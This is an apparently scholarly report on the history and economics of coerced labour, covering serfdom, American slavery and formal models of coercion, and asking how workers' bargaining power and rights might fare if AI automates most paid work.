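# Coerced labour, workers' rights and politics after automation

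## The question and the terms it needs

Coerced labour is work that one party obtains from another by force or the threat of force, including the threat of legal punishment for leaving. Slavery and serfdom are the best-known forms. Another was indenture, a contract that bound a worker to an employer for a fixed term and that courts enforced with punishment. Free labour is work that a person may refuse or quit without punishment from the employer or the state. Most people in rich countries now work on those terms, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that for most of human history the bulk of labour transactions rested on the threat of force.

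Over the past 250 years, approximately, working people in many countries have gained legal freedom, the vote, and public pensions, schooling and health care. One explanation is that employers and governments needed workers' labour and could not get it without their agreement. If this is right, the gains may be secure only while employers and governments still need that labour.

However, economic need alone cannot have produced these rights. In 1860, enslaved people in the United States were worth more than $3 billion to their owners, according to figures compiled in *Slavery* (Engerman, Sutch and Wright), but they had almost no rights. In 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who sued for his freedom. The majority held that enslaved people were not citizens and could expect no protection from the federal government or the courts, according to DocsTeach, a teaching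 site of the US National Archives. Southern states did punish some people who killed slaves, but those laws protected the owner's investment. *Slavery Law*, an encyclopedia article, attributes them to the rising value of slave property, and adds that no black person, slave or free, could testify against a white person in the South. Slave prices also reflected the enslaver's interests. According to *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025), they were based on what an enslaver could extract and left out the harm to the enslaved.

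### Labour, consent and other holds

People arguing about work and rights often treat three questions as one. Do elites need a group's labour? Do they need the group's consent to get it? Does the group have any other power over them, such as votes, arms, allies or property? Elites here are the people who control the main productive assets, the state or both. Cotton planters badly needed the labour of enslaved people but did not need their consent, because planters could force them to work and the state would help. Enslaved people had very little other power over the planters.

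Arms and allies could matter even for people who were forced to work. Early in the eighteenth century, planters in South Carolina held enslaved Native Americans, about 2,000 at the peak around 1720. The colonial assembly then ended the practice because, as Engerman and colleagues report, it feared new wars with the region's tribes. The planters still wanted workers, and by 1730 two thirds of the colony's population was black. Enslaved Africans had no armed nation nearby for the assembly to fear.

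The table gives one example of each main combination of answers.

| Group | Do elites need its labour? | Do they need its consent to work? | Does it have another hold? | Typical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unionised worker of 1950 | Yes | Yes, since the worker can quit or strike | Yes, a vote | Can bargain over pay and press for rights |
| A slave in the American South | Yes | No, since owner and state can compel the work | Almost none | High value to the owner, almost no rights |
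| A people removed from its land | No, elites want the land | No | Too little to keep the land | Expulsion |
| A pensioner who votes | No | No | Yes, a vote and a legal claim to income | An income without work |

The Native Americans removed from the cotton belt are a case of redundancy, the condition of people whose labour elites do not want at any wage that would support them. Redundancy could exist on the same land as slavery. The United States forced almost 50,000 Native Americans off land to which they held title in the south-west of the cotton belt, and slaveholders then brought in enslaved workers to farm it. Elites wanted the labour of the enslaved workers but only the land of the Native Americans, and neither group had much say.

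The pensioner shows that a person can keep an income and full rights when nobody wants her labour. Her case is weaker evidence than it looks, because her security might rest on other facts as much as on her vote. She probably worked for decades and paid contributions, and she lives among workers who expect to grow old themselves. *Citizenship and Social Class* (Marshall, 1950) describes how British paupers, who lived on poor relief, lost their personal liberty in practice when they entered the workhouse, and lost by law any vote they had, a rule that lasted until 1918. Like the pensioner, paupers received support without working for it, but they could not vote against a government that cut it.

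The "yes" and "no" entries in the table are simplifications. Slaves sometimes withheld their labour together, and owners sometimes made concessions to get more work from them. Van der Linden's *The World Wide Web of Work* cites research on the Jamaican rising of 1831, which began as something close to a modern strike, with acts of defiance but no killing. It became an armed conflict after the local militia responded with force. The slaves' consent therefore had some value to the planters, but the planters could also get the work done by force, as they did in this case.

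### The outside option and the cost of coercion

An outside option is what a worker can get by refusing or leaving the job: another job, land, flight or public support. Economists have long used the idea to explain wages. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend it to force. In their model an employer offers terms to a worker and also chooses how much harm to threaten if the worker refuses. The worker accepts when

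expected pay − expected punishment on the job − cost of effort ≥ *ū* − *g*

where *ū* is the value of the outside option and *g* is the harm that the employer can inflict before the worker gets away. A made-up example shows how it works. Suppose a labourer could live on a plot of frontier land at a standard worth 10 shillings a week to him, after allowing for the toil. An employer with no power to punish has to offer terms at least as good. An employer who can make leaving cost the labourer the equivalent of 7 shillings has to offer terms worth only 3. Force works in this model by making refusal worse, and the threat can be enough without the blow.

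The employer has to pay for that power. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the means of coercion "guns", which include guards, the confiscation of identity papers, friendly courts and hired strikebreakers as well as weapons. Each further unit of threat costs more than the one before, and the costs at every level depend on law and technology, including whether slavery is legal. In a wider sense, the cost of coercion is everything it takes to compel people: guards, courts, patrols, lost output and the risk of revolt. It does not include the suffering of the people compelled, which their employers do not pay for. Whether an elite needs consent therefore depends a good deal on the cost of coercion relative to the cost of consent. Employers can do without people's agreement when compulsion is cheap, but have to make an offer people will accept when it is expensive or the law does not support it.

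Bargaining power is the ability to win concessions by withholding something that the other side cannot cheaply replace or seize. Steinfeld (2009), in *Coercion/Consent in Labour*, describes an ordinary labour market as a system of mutual threats. The employer can withhold the worker's livelihood, the worker can withhold labour that the business needs to earn anything, and each makes concessions to keep the other from carrying out the threat. The strength of each threat depends on the alternatives. High unemployment strengthens the employer because it makes workers easier to replace and other jobs harder to find. Unemployment insurance strengthens the worker because it makes losing the job less harmful. To give a worker bargaining power, labour must be hard both to replace and to seize. A slave's labour was hard to replace, but an owner could seize it, and a worker whom nobody can force may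 still have no bargaining power if a substitute is cheap.

### Where coercion begins

The standard legal definition of forced labour comes from the International Labour Organisation's *Forced Labour Convention, 1930* (1930), which covers all work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which the person "has not offered himself voluntarily". The League of Nations' definition of slavery, adopted four years earlier, depended on whether someone exercised the powers of ownership over a person. The Convention has no such requirement, so it also covers forced labourers whom no one owns.

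The convention exempts compulsory military service, normal civic obligations, emergency work and minor communal services. It also exempts convict labour, provided that a public authority supervises it and does not hire the prisoners out to private parties. Conscripts and convicts nevertheless work under threat of force, so theirs is coerced labour in the plain sense of the term, whatever justification a state may have for it. Governments were also cautious about the ban itself. The convention banned forced labour for private employers at once, but let authorities go on using it for public purposes during a transitional period. They could take men aged 18 to 45 for up to sixty days a year, but no more than a quarter of a community's able-bodied men at one time. The lawmaking is still going on, and Italy and Nepal ratified the International Labour Organisation's *Protocol of 2014 to the Forced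 Labour Convention, 1930* (2014) in the summer of 2026.

No definition of this kind gives a clean boundary, and some scholars doubt that one exists. Steinfeld and Engerman (1997), in *Labor*, argue that almost everyone who works does so to avoid something worse, such as the whip for a slave or hunger for a wage worker. They point out that even a seemingly natural pressure like hunger depends on the law of property, which stops a person without money from eating food that already exists or planting on land that someone else owns. On their account, labour systems lie along a continuum, and a single system may be harsher at some stages than at others, from how people enter the work to how managers drive them and whether they can leave.

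American judges ran into the same difficulty in a case that Steinfeld recounts. In the early 1960s David Shackney, who owned a chicken farm in Connecticut, recruited the Oros family from Mexico on a two-year contract that required work every day of the year. The family signed promissory notes for their travel costs, and a friend in Mexico who owned a house co-signed them. Once on the farm, they were afraid to leave because Shackney threatened to have them deported and the friend's house taken. A trial court convicted him of holding them in involuntary servitude, which the US constitution forbids. In 1964 an appeal court reversed the conviction. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that a worker facing deportation still had a choice, however painful, between continued work and physical freedom. A second judge on the panel wanted to consider how powerful a threat was, regardless of its type. Steinfeld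 objects to Friendly's reasoning because a worker whom an employer threatens with prison has a choice too. In the late 1980s the Supreme Court limited involuntary servitude to work under physical or legal coercion, and allowed that threatening an immigrant with deportation might count as legal coercion.

Steinfeld concludes that the line between free and coerced labour is a moral and political judgement about which pressures are acceptable. He is right that pressures vary in severity and that an economic threat can be worse than a legal one. Some nineteenth-century English workers chose a short prison term so they could move to a better-paid job. The distinction still matters for bargaining power, because a worker who can leave without punishment can set one employer against another or join a strike. Even Steinfeld and Engerman accept that economic pressure usually leaves a wider range of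 alternatives than prison or violence does. Deportation for quitting is a punishment by the state, so the Oroses' work counts as coerced. The threat to their friend's house is a harder case, since any lender may enforce a debt.

### Civil, political and social rights

"Rights" also need to be divided into kinds, because groups have often held some without others. The usual division comes from the British sociologist T. H. Marshall. Civil rights are those that individual freedom requires: liberty of the person, freedom of speech and belief, the right to own property and make contracts, and access to justice. Political rights are the right to vote and to hold office. Social rights run from a minimum of economic welfare and security to a full share in the way of life that a society regards as civilised. Marshall linked civil rights to the courts, political rights to parliament and local councils,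 and social rights to schools and social services. The main means of providing social rights is the welfare state, meaning public pensions, insurance, health care and income support that people can claim by law.

Marshall argued that in Britain civil rights took shape in the eighteenth century, political rights in the nineteenth and social rights in the twentieth, though he allowed for overlap. After the Reform Act of 1832 fewer than one man in five could vote, and Parliament did not attach the vote to the person, rather than to property or rent, until 1918. Social rights were also not simply added to the other two. Early factory laws limited the hours of women and children, whom the law did not treat as citizens, but left men out on the reasoning that a full citizen should be free to make his own contract.

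Marshall's dates for civil rights look too early for manual workers. He thought that by the early nineteenth century the law had accepted a man's right to choose his occupation and where to pursue it. Yet by Steinfeld's account, for roughly the first three quarters of that century English courts could send most manual wage workers to prison with hard labour for leaving a job before their term was up, and they sent thousands. Marshall did note that the right to strike came later than the other civil rights. The rights to quit and to strike are the civil rights that matter most for bargaining power, since a worker without them has little to withhold from an employer.

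### What history can establish

Developers are building AI systems meant to do most paid work. If they succeed, elites could replace labour that they now have to obtain by consent, and workers could lose the bargaining power that may have helped win their rights.

Historical comparison is good at ruling out simple rules. American slavery alone is enough to show that demand for a group's labour does not guarantee it rights. Comparison can also expose a missing cause. For most of the nineteenth century, labour was scarcer and land cheaper in the United States than in England. If scarcity alone drove employers to use compulsion, American wage workers should have faced more of it. But Steinfeld and Engerman found that England jailed wage workers for quitting, while the Northern states did not jail even contract workers whose passage an employer had paid. They point to differences in political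 power, courts, social norms and the bargaining strength of labour, which the scarcity rule leaves out.

It is much harder to say what would have happened if one thing had been different. Engerman and colleagues doubt that historical data alone can settle how American slavery would have developed without the Civil War. The 1850 and 1860 censuses recorded few fugitives, and known revolts were not becoming more frequent, so the system does not appear to have been crumbling in 1860, but we can infer little from this about what its condition would have been in 1900. The same difficulty affects any claim that workers would have gone without the vote if employers had not needed them, because democracy, industry, mass armies and trade unions developed in the same countries at about the same time.

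Automation adds a further problem because history offers no example of an elite that could do without nearly everyone. Past elites could often do without particular groups, but they always depended on somebody's work. A planter did not need his slaves' consent, but he needed overseers and patrols, and a government clearing people from their land needed soldiers who would obey.

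## When employers use force instead of wages

Employers who need workers can attract them with pay or compel them with threats. According to one long-standing theory, the choice depends on land. People who can easily get farms of their own will work for someone else only at a wage that leaves the employer little or no profit, so employers who want a profit turn to slavery or serfdom. If that is right, people can lose their freedom because their labour is needed. A rival theory holds that a scarcity of workers helps them gain or keep their freedom, because they have other places to go.

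### Free land and unfree workers

Nieboer's *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1910) compared reports on hunting, herding and farming peoples from around the world. He distinguished open resources, where people can still make a living from land that nobody owns, from closed resources, where all the usable land has an owner. He generally found slavery and serfdom only where resources were open, since nobody there had to work for another person and force was the only way to get a labourer. On Pacific islands where all the land had owners, landless people did the drudgery for landlords. No law tied them to the soil, but they had to ask the landlords for work.

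Open resources did not always lead to slavery. Hunting peoples seldom kept slaves, partly because a slave sent out to hunt could easily escape. Fishing peoples on the Pacific coast of North America, who had plentiful food, permanent homes and a good deal of trade, often kept them.

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, came to the same idea through Russian history. From the late fifteenth century the Russian state fought long wars that it could not pay for out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. The conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants left the central districts in large numbers. Great lords lured others away with privileges and protection. The smaller landholders wanted the government to stop peasants from moving. Peasant communities also objected to departures, because those who stayed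 had to pay the taxes of those who had left until the next census. Russian peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later.

The economist Domar then worked out the logic. If good land is free to all, a hired man wants at least as much as he could make on his own farm, and paying him that leaves nothing for his employer. If the government reserves all the land for a class of owners, peasants have to work for an owner, but the owners compete for them and push the wage up to almost everything a peasant produces. The owners can collect a large income only if the government also forbids peasants to move. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, but no large landlord class. Russia had plentiful land and a landlord class, and its peasants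 lost their freedom. In a crowded country, landlords could live on rents from free tenants.

He also asked when an owner would give up slavery. A free worker may produce more than a slave, but the owner has to weigh that gain against the difference between a wage and a slave's keep. Suppose a free worker produces goods worth £100 a year and a slave £80, while the wage is £60 and the slave's keep £30. The slave leaves the owner £50 and the free worker only £40. If population growth pushed the wage down to £40 and nothing else changed, the free worker would leave the owner £60, and he would make more by freeing his slaves and hiring workers. Slavery could end in this way without much benefit to the former slaves, who, in Domar's words, "become free provided they stay poor".

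Domar acknowledged that taking the government's behaviour as given was a weakness of his theory. Landowners need a state or some other power to stop peasants from leaving, and the theory does not explain when they will get one. Free land is therefore not sufficient for serfdom, as the American North showed. It is not necessary either, since serfdom could continue or even begin after the free land was gone. Domar criticised Nieboer for ignoring the role of government and for treating free land as both necessary and sufficient.

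Later work has added other conditions. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* puts Domar's idea into a formal model in which the outcome also depends on who owns the land at the start. *Economics of Slavery in the Eighteenth-Century Cape Colony* treats why slavery began and why it lasted as separate questions. Slaves worked on many of the colony's wine and wheat farms, but demand from those farmers did not first bring slavery there.

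### The Black Death and the eastern exception

Serfdom declined in England and most of western Europe after the Black Death, although Domar's reasoning implies that lords should have tightened it. The plague reached England in 1348 and left far fewer people on the same amount of land across much of Europe. English landlords did try to hold down wages and press their tenants harder, but this did not prevent serfdom's decline.

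The historian M. M. Postan had already argued that population growth in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries left English serfs with few alternatives, which let lords demand more of them. After the plague, serfs could take up vacant farms or find work in town, and lords who demanded too much lost their tenants. In this report's terms, labour scarcity improved the serfs' outside option. Douglass North and Robert Thomas extended the argument to western Europe.

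Domar and Postan disagreed even about the period before the plague. Domar thought the thirteenth century supported his theory, because he understood serfdom to have been in decline by 1300 while population was growing. He admitted that his theory was of little use for the years after 1348, and looked for another reason why English peasants might have escaped a return to serfdom. He considered sheep farming, which needs a lot of land and few workers, but could not show that it had grown, because legal exports of English wool, raw and as cloth, fell from 12 million pounds in weight in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He fell back on a political explanation. The plague had probably not hit every estate equally, and lords who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted the freedom to attract peasants from other estates. This division left landowners in a poor position to demand a ban on peasants'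 movement.

Robert Brenner rejected both theories in 1976. He pointed out that land became more plentiful relative to labour across Europe after the plague, yet serfdom declined in some countries and intensified in others. From 1500 onwards, lords in much of eastern Europe demanded more forced labour than before, which historians call the second serfdom. Brenner concluded that the outcome depended on the struggle between lords and peasants, not on the scarcity of labour. Many historians have since agreed that each country needs its own explanation, though they disagree about what those explanations are.

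Brenner's comparison is strong evidence that labour scarcity neither always frees workers nor always enslaves them. It is weaker evidence that scarcity had no effect, because the countries also differed in their laws, their towns and the power of their lords, and those differences could have hidden an effect. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, dealt with this problem by comparing villages within a single serf society, Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. They used a tax survey that recorded in 1757 how much unpaid work each village owed its lord. Of the 11,349 villages with usable records, 84 per cent owed some, and villages with more land per household owed more.

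That pattern might have had another cause, such as the kind of work a lord needed done. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in a later paper also called *Was Domar Right?*, studied 5,199 villages that also had figures from 1654. They used each village's land per household in 1654 to predict the figure for 1757, then tested whether villages with more predicted land faced heavier labour demands, allowing for differences between lords' estates. Ten per cent more land per household raised the human labour lords extracted by up to 4 per cent, though the effect faded to nothing in the few villages with the most land. The effect was larger when they also counted draught animals, at more than 5 per cent in nearly 95 per cent of the villages, possibly because a lord could more easily check whether a team of animals had turned up.

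Bohemian lords evidently demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer, but they did so under a law that already favoured them. Serfs needed permission to leave a village, lords had to return each other's runaways, and people who left illegally risked fines, prison or reprisals against their families. Scarcity was therefore unlikely to improve serfs' options elsewhere. The study supports Domar for places where the law already restricts workers from leaving, but it does not settle how such laws came about.

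### How an employer chooses between pay and threats

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a scarcity of labour can increase or reduce coercion. The employer chooses the threat *g* at a cost of *ηχ*(*g*), where *χ* rises increasingly steeply with *g* and a higher *η* raises the cost of any level of force. At the same time, he offers a contract with a wage *w* if the work succeeds and a punishment *p* if it fails.

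The worker then accepts, or flees and gets *ū* − *g*. If she accepts, she chooses her effort *a*, a number between 0 and 1 that is also the chance of success. Effort costs her *c*(*a*), and each further bit of effort costs more than the last. Success brings the employer output worth *Px*, the quantity *x* times its price *P*, and failure brings him nothing. Their expected payoffs are

employer: *a*(*Px* − *w*) − *ηχ*(*g*)

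worker: *aw* − (1 − *a*)*p* − *c*(*a*)

The worker's effort depends on how much better success is for her than failure, which is *w* + *p*. She works harder until a little more effort would cost her as much as it adds to her expected return. If *c*′(*a*) is the cost of that last bit of effort, she stops where *w* + *p* = *c*′(*a*). The employer also has to make the contract as good as fleeing, and he has no reason to make it better. Together these two conditions fix the wage:

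*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*

One more unit of threat therefore lowers the wage by one unit. The employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so each extra unit saves him *a* on average. He increases his capacity for harm until the next unit would cost as much as it saves, which happens when *ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*.

This is why effort and coercion rise together. An employer who wants more effort has to pay for success more often, so a threat that lowers the wage saves him more money. A coerced worker is therefore better off with a less productive employer. In ordinary labour markets, productive firms tend to share some of their gains with their workers, but in this model they use more force.

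Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that force always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, even when it makes the employer richer. Each unit of threat lowers the worker's welfare by a full unit but saves the employer only a fraction of one, and the employer also has to pay for the means of carrying it out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this result to answer the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who had argued that Southern slavery was productive and might therefore have been efficient. Slaves could work very hard, and even receive a material income close to that of free labourers, while the system harmed them more than it benefited their owners.

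### A worked example

Suppose that effort costs the worker *c*(*a*) = −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*, where ln is the natural logarithm. An effort of 0.5 then costs her 0.19, and an effort of 0.9 costs 1.40. Suppose also that force costs the employer *g*²/2 and that *η* is 1. The rule for force becomes simply *g* = *a*, the wage becomes *ū* − *g* − ln(1 − *a*), and the employer's profit is

*a*[*Px* − *ū* + *g* + ln(1 − *a*)] − *g*²/2

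He gets the most profit from the level of effort at which

*Px* − *ū* + *a* + ln(1 − *a*) − *a*/(1 − *a*) = 0

The table gives the solution for four combinations of labour demand and outside option, in arbitrary units. A worker who receives no pay, makes no effort and suffers no punishment has a payoff of zero.

| Value of success, *Px* | Outside option, *ū* | Coercion and effort, *g* = *a* | Wage for success | Punishment for failure | Employer's profit | Worker's payoff, *ū* − *g* |
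|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.43 | −0.32 |

In the first row, the worker ends up slightly worse off than with nothing, but she accepts because fleeing would be no better. In the second row, her outside option is 0.2 better, and her payoff rises by 0.23. The employer responds to her better outside option with lighter threats, because a worker with somewhere to go costs more to motivate. He settles for less effort, pays out less often, and so has less to gain from force.

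In the third row, the outside option is the same as in the first, but the value of success falls from 2 to 1.5. Coercion falls from 0.55 to 0.46, and the worker is a little better off than in the first row. In the fourth row, demand is just as low, but the outside option has dropped to 0.2. Coercion is slightly lower than in the first row, yet the worker's payoff is −0.32, the worst in the table.

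Lower demand for labour therefore reduces coercion, but it helps the worker only if her outside option does not fall much. With *Px* at 1.5, a fall in the outside option from 0.5 to about 0.42 is enough to cancel her gain from the lower demand. The gap between *Px* and *ū* is 1.3 in both the second and fourth rows, so the employer uses the same force and makes the same profit. The worker is worse off by 0.5 in the fourth row, which is exactly the difference in her outside option.

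### Why scarcity can free workers or bind them

A shortage of workers usually has two opposing effects on coercion. It reduces output, which raises the price employers get for what they sell. Workers' effort is then worth more to employers, which gives them more reason to use force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour-demand effect, and it corresponds to Domar's theory. Prosecutions of British workers who broke their contracts likewise rose with the demand for labour in the nineteenth century. A shortage also raises what workers could earn away from coercive employers, for instance in a town. This outside-option effect reduces coercion and corresponds to Postan's theory.

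The net result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a shortage in the economy in the first row of the table raises the value of success from 2 to 2.5, while the outside option stays at 0.5. Coercion then rises from 0.55 to 0.62, and the worker's payoff falls to −0.12. If the shortage instead raises the value of success only to 2.1 but raises the outside option to 0.8, coercion falls to 0.52 and her payoff rises to 0.28.

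This gives Acemoglu and Wolitzky a possible answer to Brenner. They suggest that in the west the plague improved the serfs' alternatives more than it raised the price of the lords' crops. In the east the loss of population coincided with strong western demand for grain and other farm goods, and towns were too few and too weak to offer serfs much escape.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure either effect. Klein and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so across countries, because the necessary records do not survive. Their figures give the argument some support on one point. They found very little sign that Bohemian villages near towns owed less forced labour, and villages near some kinds of town owed more. Towns there restricted the crafts and trades of serfs who competed with their own citizens, so a nearby town may have given lords a market without giving serfs a refuge.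 However, the figures on towns are only correlations, and Klein and colleagues do not treat them as proof of cause.

When one employer uses more force, it also becomes worthwhile for others to use more, because workers who flee them may end up with that employer and so have less to gain by leaving. Suppose that life outside the coercive sector is worth 0.7 to a worker, that she has a one in four chance of ending up with another coercive employer if she flees, and that all such employers use force of 0.5. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula, her outside option is then about 0.53 instead of 0.7.

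Scarcity alone is a poor guide to whether workers will be free, because a further effect works against Domar. Employers often have to invest in force before they know how many workers they will be able to catch, and a fort or a patrol is a better investment where there are many people to control. This would help to explain an earlier finding by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that European colonisers were more likely to set up coercive institutions in densely populated places.

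### Why force may pay even when wages are low

Domar expected employers to lose interest in force once free workers would work for little more than their keep. He assumed that employers compete for workers. Where they do not, employers may have monopsony power, meaning they can set wages because workers cannot easily change jobs. Suresh Naidu (2020) used this idea in *American Slavery and Labour Market Power* to explain why employers may prefer force even where free wages are low.

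Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employer has ten workers at 10 shillings a week each. To attract an eleventh, he would have to offer 11 shillings and pay the other ten the same. His weekly wage bill would rise from 100 shillings to 121, so the eleventh worker would cost him 21. If that worker would add output worth 18 shillings, the employer will not hire him, although 18 is far more than the going wage. He is short of labour at the wage he pays but unwilling to raise it. If he could force an eleventh man to work for 10 shillings, he would gain 8, less the cost of forcing him.

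Low wages can therefore be a sign that employers have power over workers, and they do not guarantee that employers have all the workers they want. Even in modern labour markets, it is common for workers to be paid less than their work brings in. According to *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, a worker at the average American manufacturing plant earns 65 cents of each additional dollar her labour brings in. These plants do not use force. The gap gives an employer a motive for coercion, but whether he acts on it depends on what coercion would cost him.

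In Domar's account, population growth eventually makes slavery pointless. Monopsony also changes this prediction. If workers have only one employer within reach, population growth may lower their wages, but the employer may still want more workers at that wage.

### Work that needs care

The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slavery is common in work that mainly requires effort and less common in work that requires care. An overseer can see whether a gang is digging fast enough and punish those who fall behind, but it is psychologically much harder to frighten people into being careful. Fenoaltea gave the example of galleys, the oared warships of the Mediterranean, which sometimes used free crews because the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers. He also thought that at least the skilled branches of factory work depended on care.

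Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a different reason for the same pattern. In their model, an employer has reason to coerce a worker more when she becomes more productive in her current job. She therefore has little incentive to learn skills specific to that job, and may even have an incentive to damage the employer's equipment. But skills she could use elsewhere reduce the coercion she faces, because they improve her options outside the job. If careful work depends on skills specific to one workplace, employers who rely on force will get little of it.

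Bohemian lords seem to have divided work along these lines. They used serfs' forced labour for unskilled tasks that were easy to supervise, and they paid servants and labourers, who were often serfs themselves, to do tasks that needed more care or skill. Both explanations predict this division, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Either way, an employer who needs careful work depends more on the worker's consent than one who needs only hard work, and a worker who can withhold care has some bargaining power even where she cannot leave.

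### What the model leaves out

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers are allowed to use force and that each pays for his own. In practice much of the force came from the state, through courts, police and laws against leaving, and employers had to act together to get it. This was hard because an individual employer could gain by luring away his neighbours' workers, even if employers as a group gained from a ban on leaving. The great Russian lords competed for peasants, while smaller landholders wanted to stop peasants from moving. An earlier version of the paper extended the results to collective coercion, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave the politics of coercion to further work. Their model can explain why employers would want a law against quitting, but not why they got one in Bohemia and failed to get one in the American North.

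The model also doesn't cover people whom nobody wants to employ. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that a worker produces enough to be worth hiring or coercing, and they have in mind employers who control valuable land or capital. If the value of success in the worked example fell to the value of the outside option, the employer would make no offer and use no force, and the worker would receive *ū*.

That might be a good outcome for someone with a farm. But for someone without land, savings or public support, *ū* may be too little to live on, even with no employer forcing them to work. The same would be true under full automation, when most people would depend on whatever they could get without selling their labour. The model also leaves out force used to take land, as in the removals from the cotton belt, because employers in the model use threats only to make people work.

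## How slavery combined high value with no rights

American slaveholders paid $400 to $600 for a prime field hand in 1800, $1,300 to $1,500 in 1850 and as much as $3,000 just before the Civil War, according to the economist Jenny Bourne. Higher prices made slaves more costly to lose, but did not give them a say in their work. Slaveholders relied on the state to help control the people they owned, and passed part of the cost of that control on to others.

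### How the system worked and who paid for it

An owner's authority over an enslaved person was nearly complete. Judge Thomas Ruffin of North Carolina wrote in *State v. Mann* (1829) that "the power of the master must be absolute". Enslaved people could not make contracts, and in rural areas they needed a written pass to leave the owner's land. Some laws forbade extreme cruelty, but prosecutors could seldom use them because neither the owner's wife nor his slaves could testify against him.

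Owners could also sell people easily. Courts gave buyers of slaves more protection than buyers of other goods. A seller had to disclose known defects and was often liable for unknown ones, and in Louisiana a buyer could cancel the purchase of someone who turned out to run away frequently. Owners also used enslaved people as security for credit, as Hornbeck and Logan note. Lenders in South Carolina included a state bank, a building and loan association and the vestry of a parish. These arrangements made slaves a safer investment, but they also meant that an owner's death or debts could put a family up for sale.

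Part of the cost of enforcing slavery fell on people who owned no slaves, who made up more than three quarters of white Southerners. County courts appointed patrols of three to five white men, who might serve one night a week for a year. Patrollers usually received some pay, but service was compulsory for most able-bodied white men unless they paid a fine or hired a substitute. An encyclopedia entry on Econlib describes the duty as a tax in kind on poor whites and small slaveholders. The economist Jeffrey Hummel, cited in the entry, used the fines to value patrollers' time at $4.5 million a year or more. That is little more than a dollar for each enslaved person, a small fraction of an owner's yearly profit even on low estimates.

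The US Congress's *Fugitive Slave Act*, approved in September 1850, extended enforcement to the free states. A claimant could bring a suspected fugitive before a federal commissioner, who could not hear the accused person's testimony. The claimant paid the commissioner $10 for a decision in his favour and $5 for a decision against him. Officers could order bystanders to help. A marshal whose prisoner escaped owed the claimant the full value of the fugitive's labour, and anyone who sheltered a fugitive risked six months in prison. If the claimant swore that he feared a rescue, officers took the prisoner south under guard at the US Treasury's expense.

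Other laws restrained owners. About half the Southern states prohibited them from teaching slaves to read and write. Statutes also banned assemblies of slaves, although courts tolerated Christmas parties and quilting bees. By 1860 most Southern states had banned owners from freeing slaves within the state or by will. An owner might have profited from letting a skilled man buy his freedom, because the man could earn more as a free worker and so offer more than his market price. But a large free black population would have made it easier for other slaves to escape or resist. The restrictions protected slaveholders as a group at the expense of individual owners and of enslaved people who could have bought their freedom.

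Owners also decided where enslaved people lived and what they did. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, mapped free and enslaved workers using the complete 1860 census returns. Within the South, counties where the climate favoured malaria had fewer free workers and more enslaved workers. There were also more enslaved workers farther from the free states. Owners took the profits from work in places that exposed enslaved people to disease and made escape harder.

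### What being valuable bought

Their high price gave enslaved people some protection against everyone except their owner. Courts held employers more responsible for injuries to hired slaves than for injuries to free workers. Railways paid damages when their engineers failed to warn slaves off the track, and overseers could owe damages for cruelty. In each case the money went to the owner. The law on kidnapping also put owners' interests first. Southern courts convicted people of stealing slaves more readily than of other crimes, but anyone who sold a free black person into slavery faced almost no penalty.

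Owners also made concessions to get better work. Many slaves had Sundays off, and some received cash bonuses or kept the produce of small plots. Skilled slaves, who sold for 40 to 55 per cent more than others, could sometimes find their own employers and live apart from their owners. James Henry Hammond, a leading South Carolina slaveholder, complained that a slave trained as a mechanic was "more than half-freed". This fits the argument that employers who need careful work depend more on their workers' consent.

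However, owners could take these concessions back. Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist, worked for wages as a caulker in the Maryland shipyards in the 1830s. He found his own jobs, agreed the pay and collected it, but every Saturday he had to hand it over to Hugh Auld, his master in Baltimore and the brother of his legal owner. When Douglass brought him six dollars, Auld sometimes gave him back six cents.

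Slaves' value gave them more bargaining power where they had a realistic chance of escape. The 1850 and 1860 censuses recorded only about 1,000 runaways a year nationwide, but the Econlib entry argues that these counts were too low and that the risk to owners was concentrated among young men near the free states. It puts reported escapes in Maryland at 1.5 per cent of prime-age men in 1850. In Maryland and Delaware, the threat of escape encouraged owners to free people voluntarily. By 1860, about half of Maryland's black population and 90 per cent of Delaware's were free. A slave in Mississippi could be worth more than one in Delaware and still have far less bargaining power, because his alternatives to staying were so much worse.

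### Births, deaths and the cost of replacement

If a high price protected health, slaves should have lived longer where owners could not easily replace them. At first sight, the history of the Americas supports this. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths exceeded births, and planters made up the losses by buying captives from Africa while the Atlantic slave trade was open. The United States banned imports from 1808, but the enslaved population of the South still grew from 1.1 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, almost entirely through births. By the time of the ban, North America had received only about 6 per cent of the Africans landed in the New World, but by 1825 the United States held 36 per cent of all slaves in the western hemisphere.

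Some owners did reason in this way. Hornbeck and Logan quote one who said in 1849 that a farmer could once "wear out one Negro to buy another", but that prices were now so high that owners should make their slaves last as long as possible.

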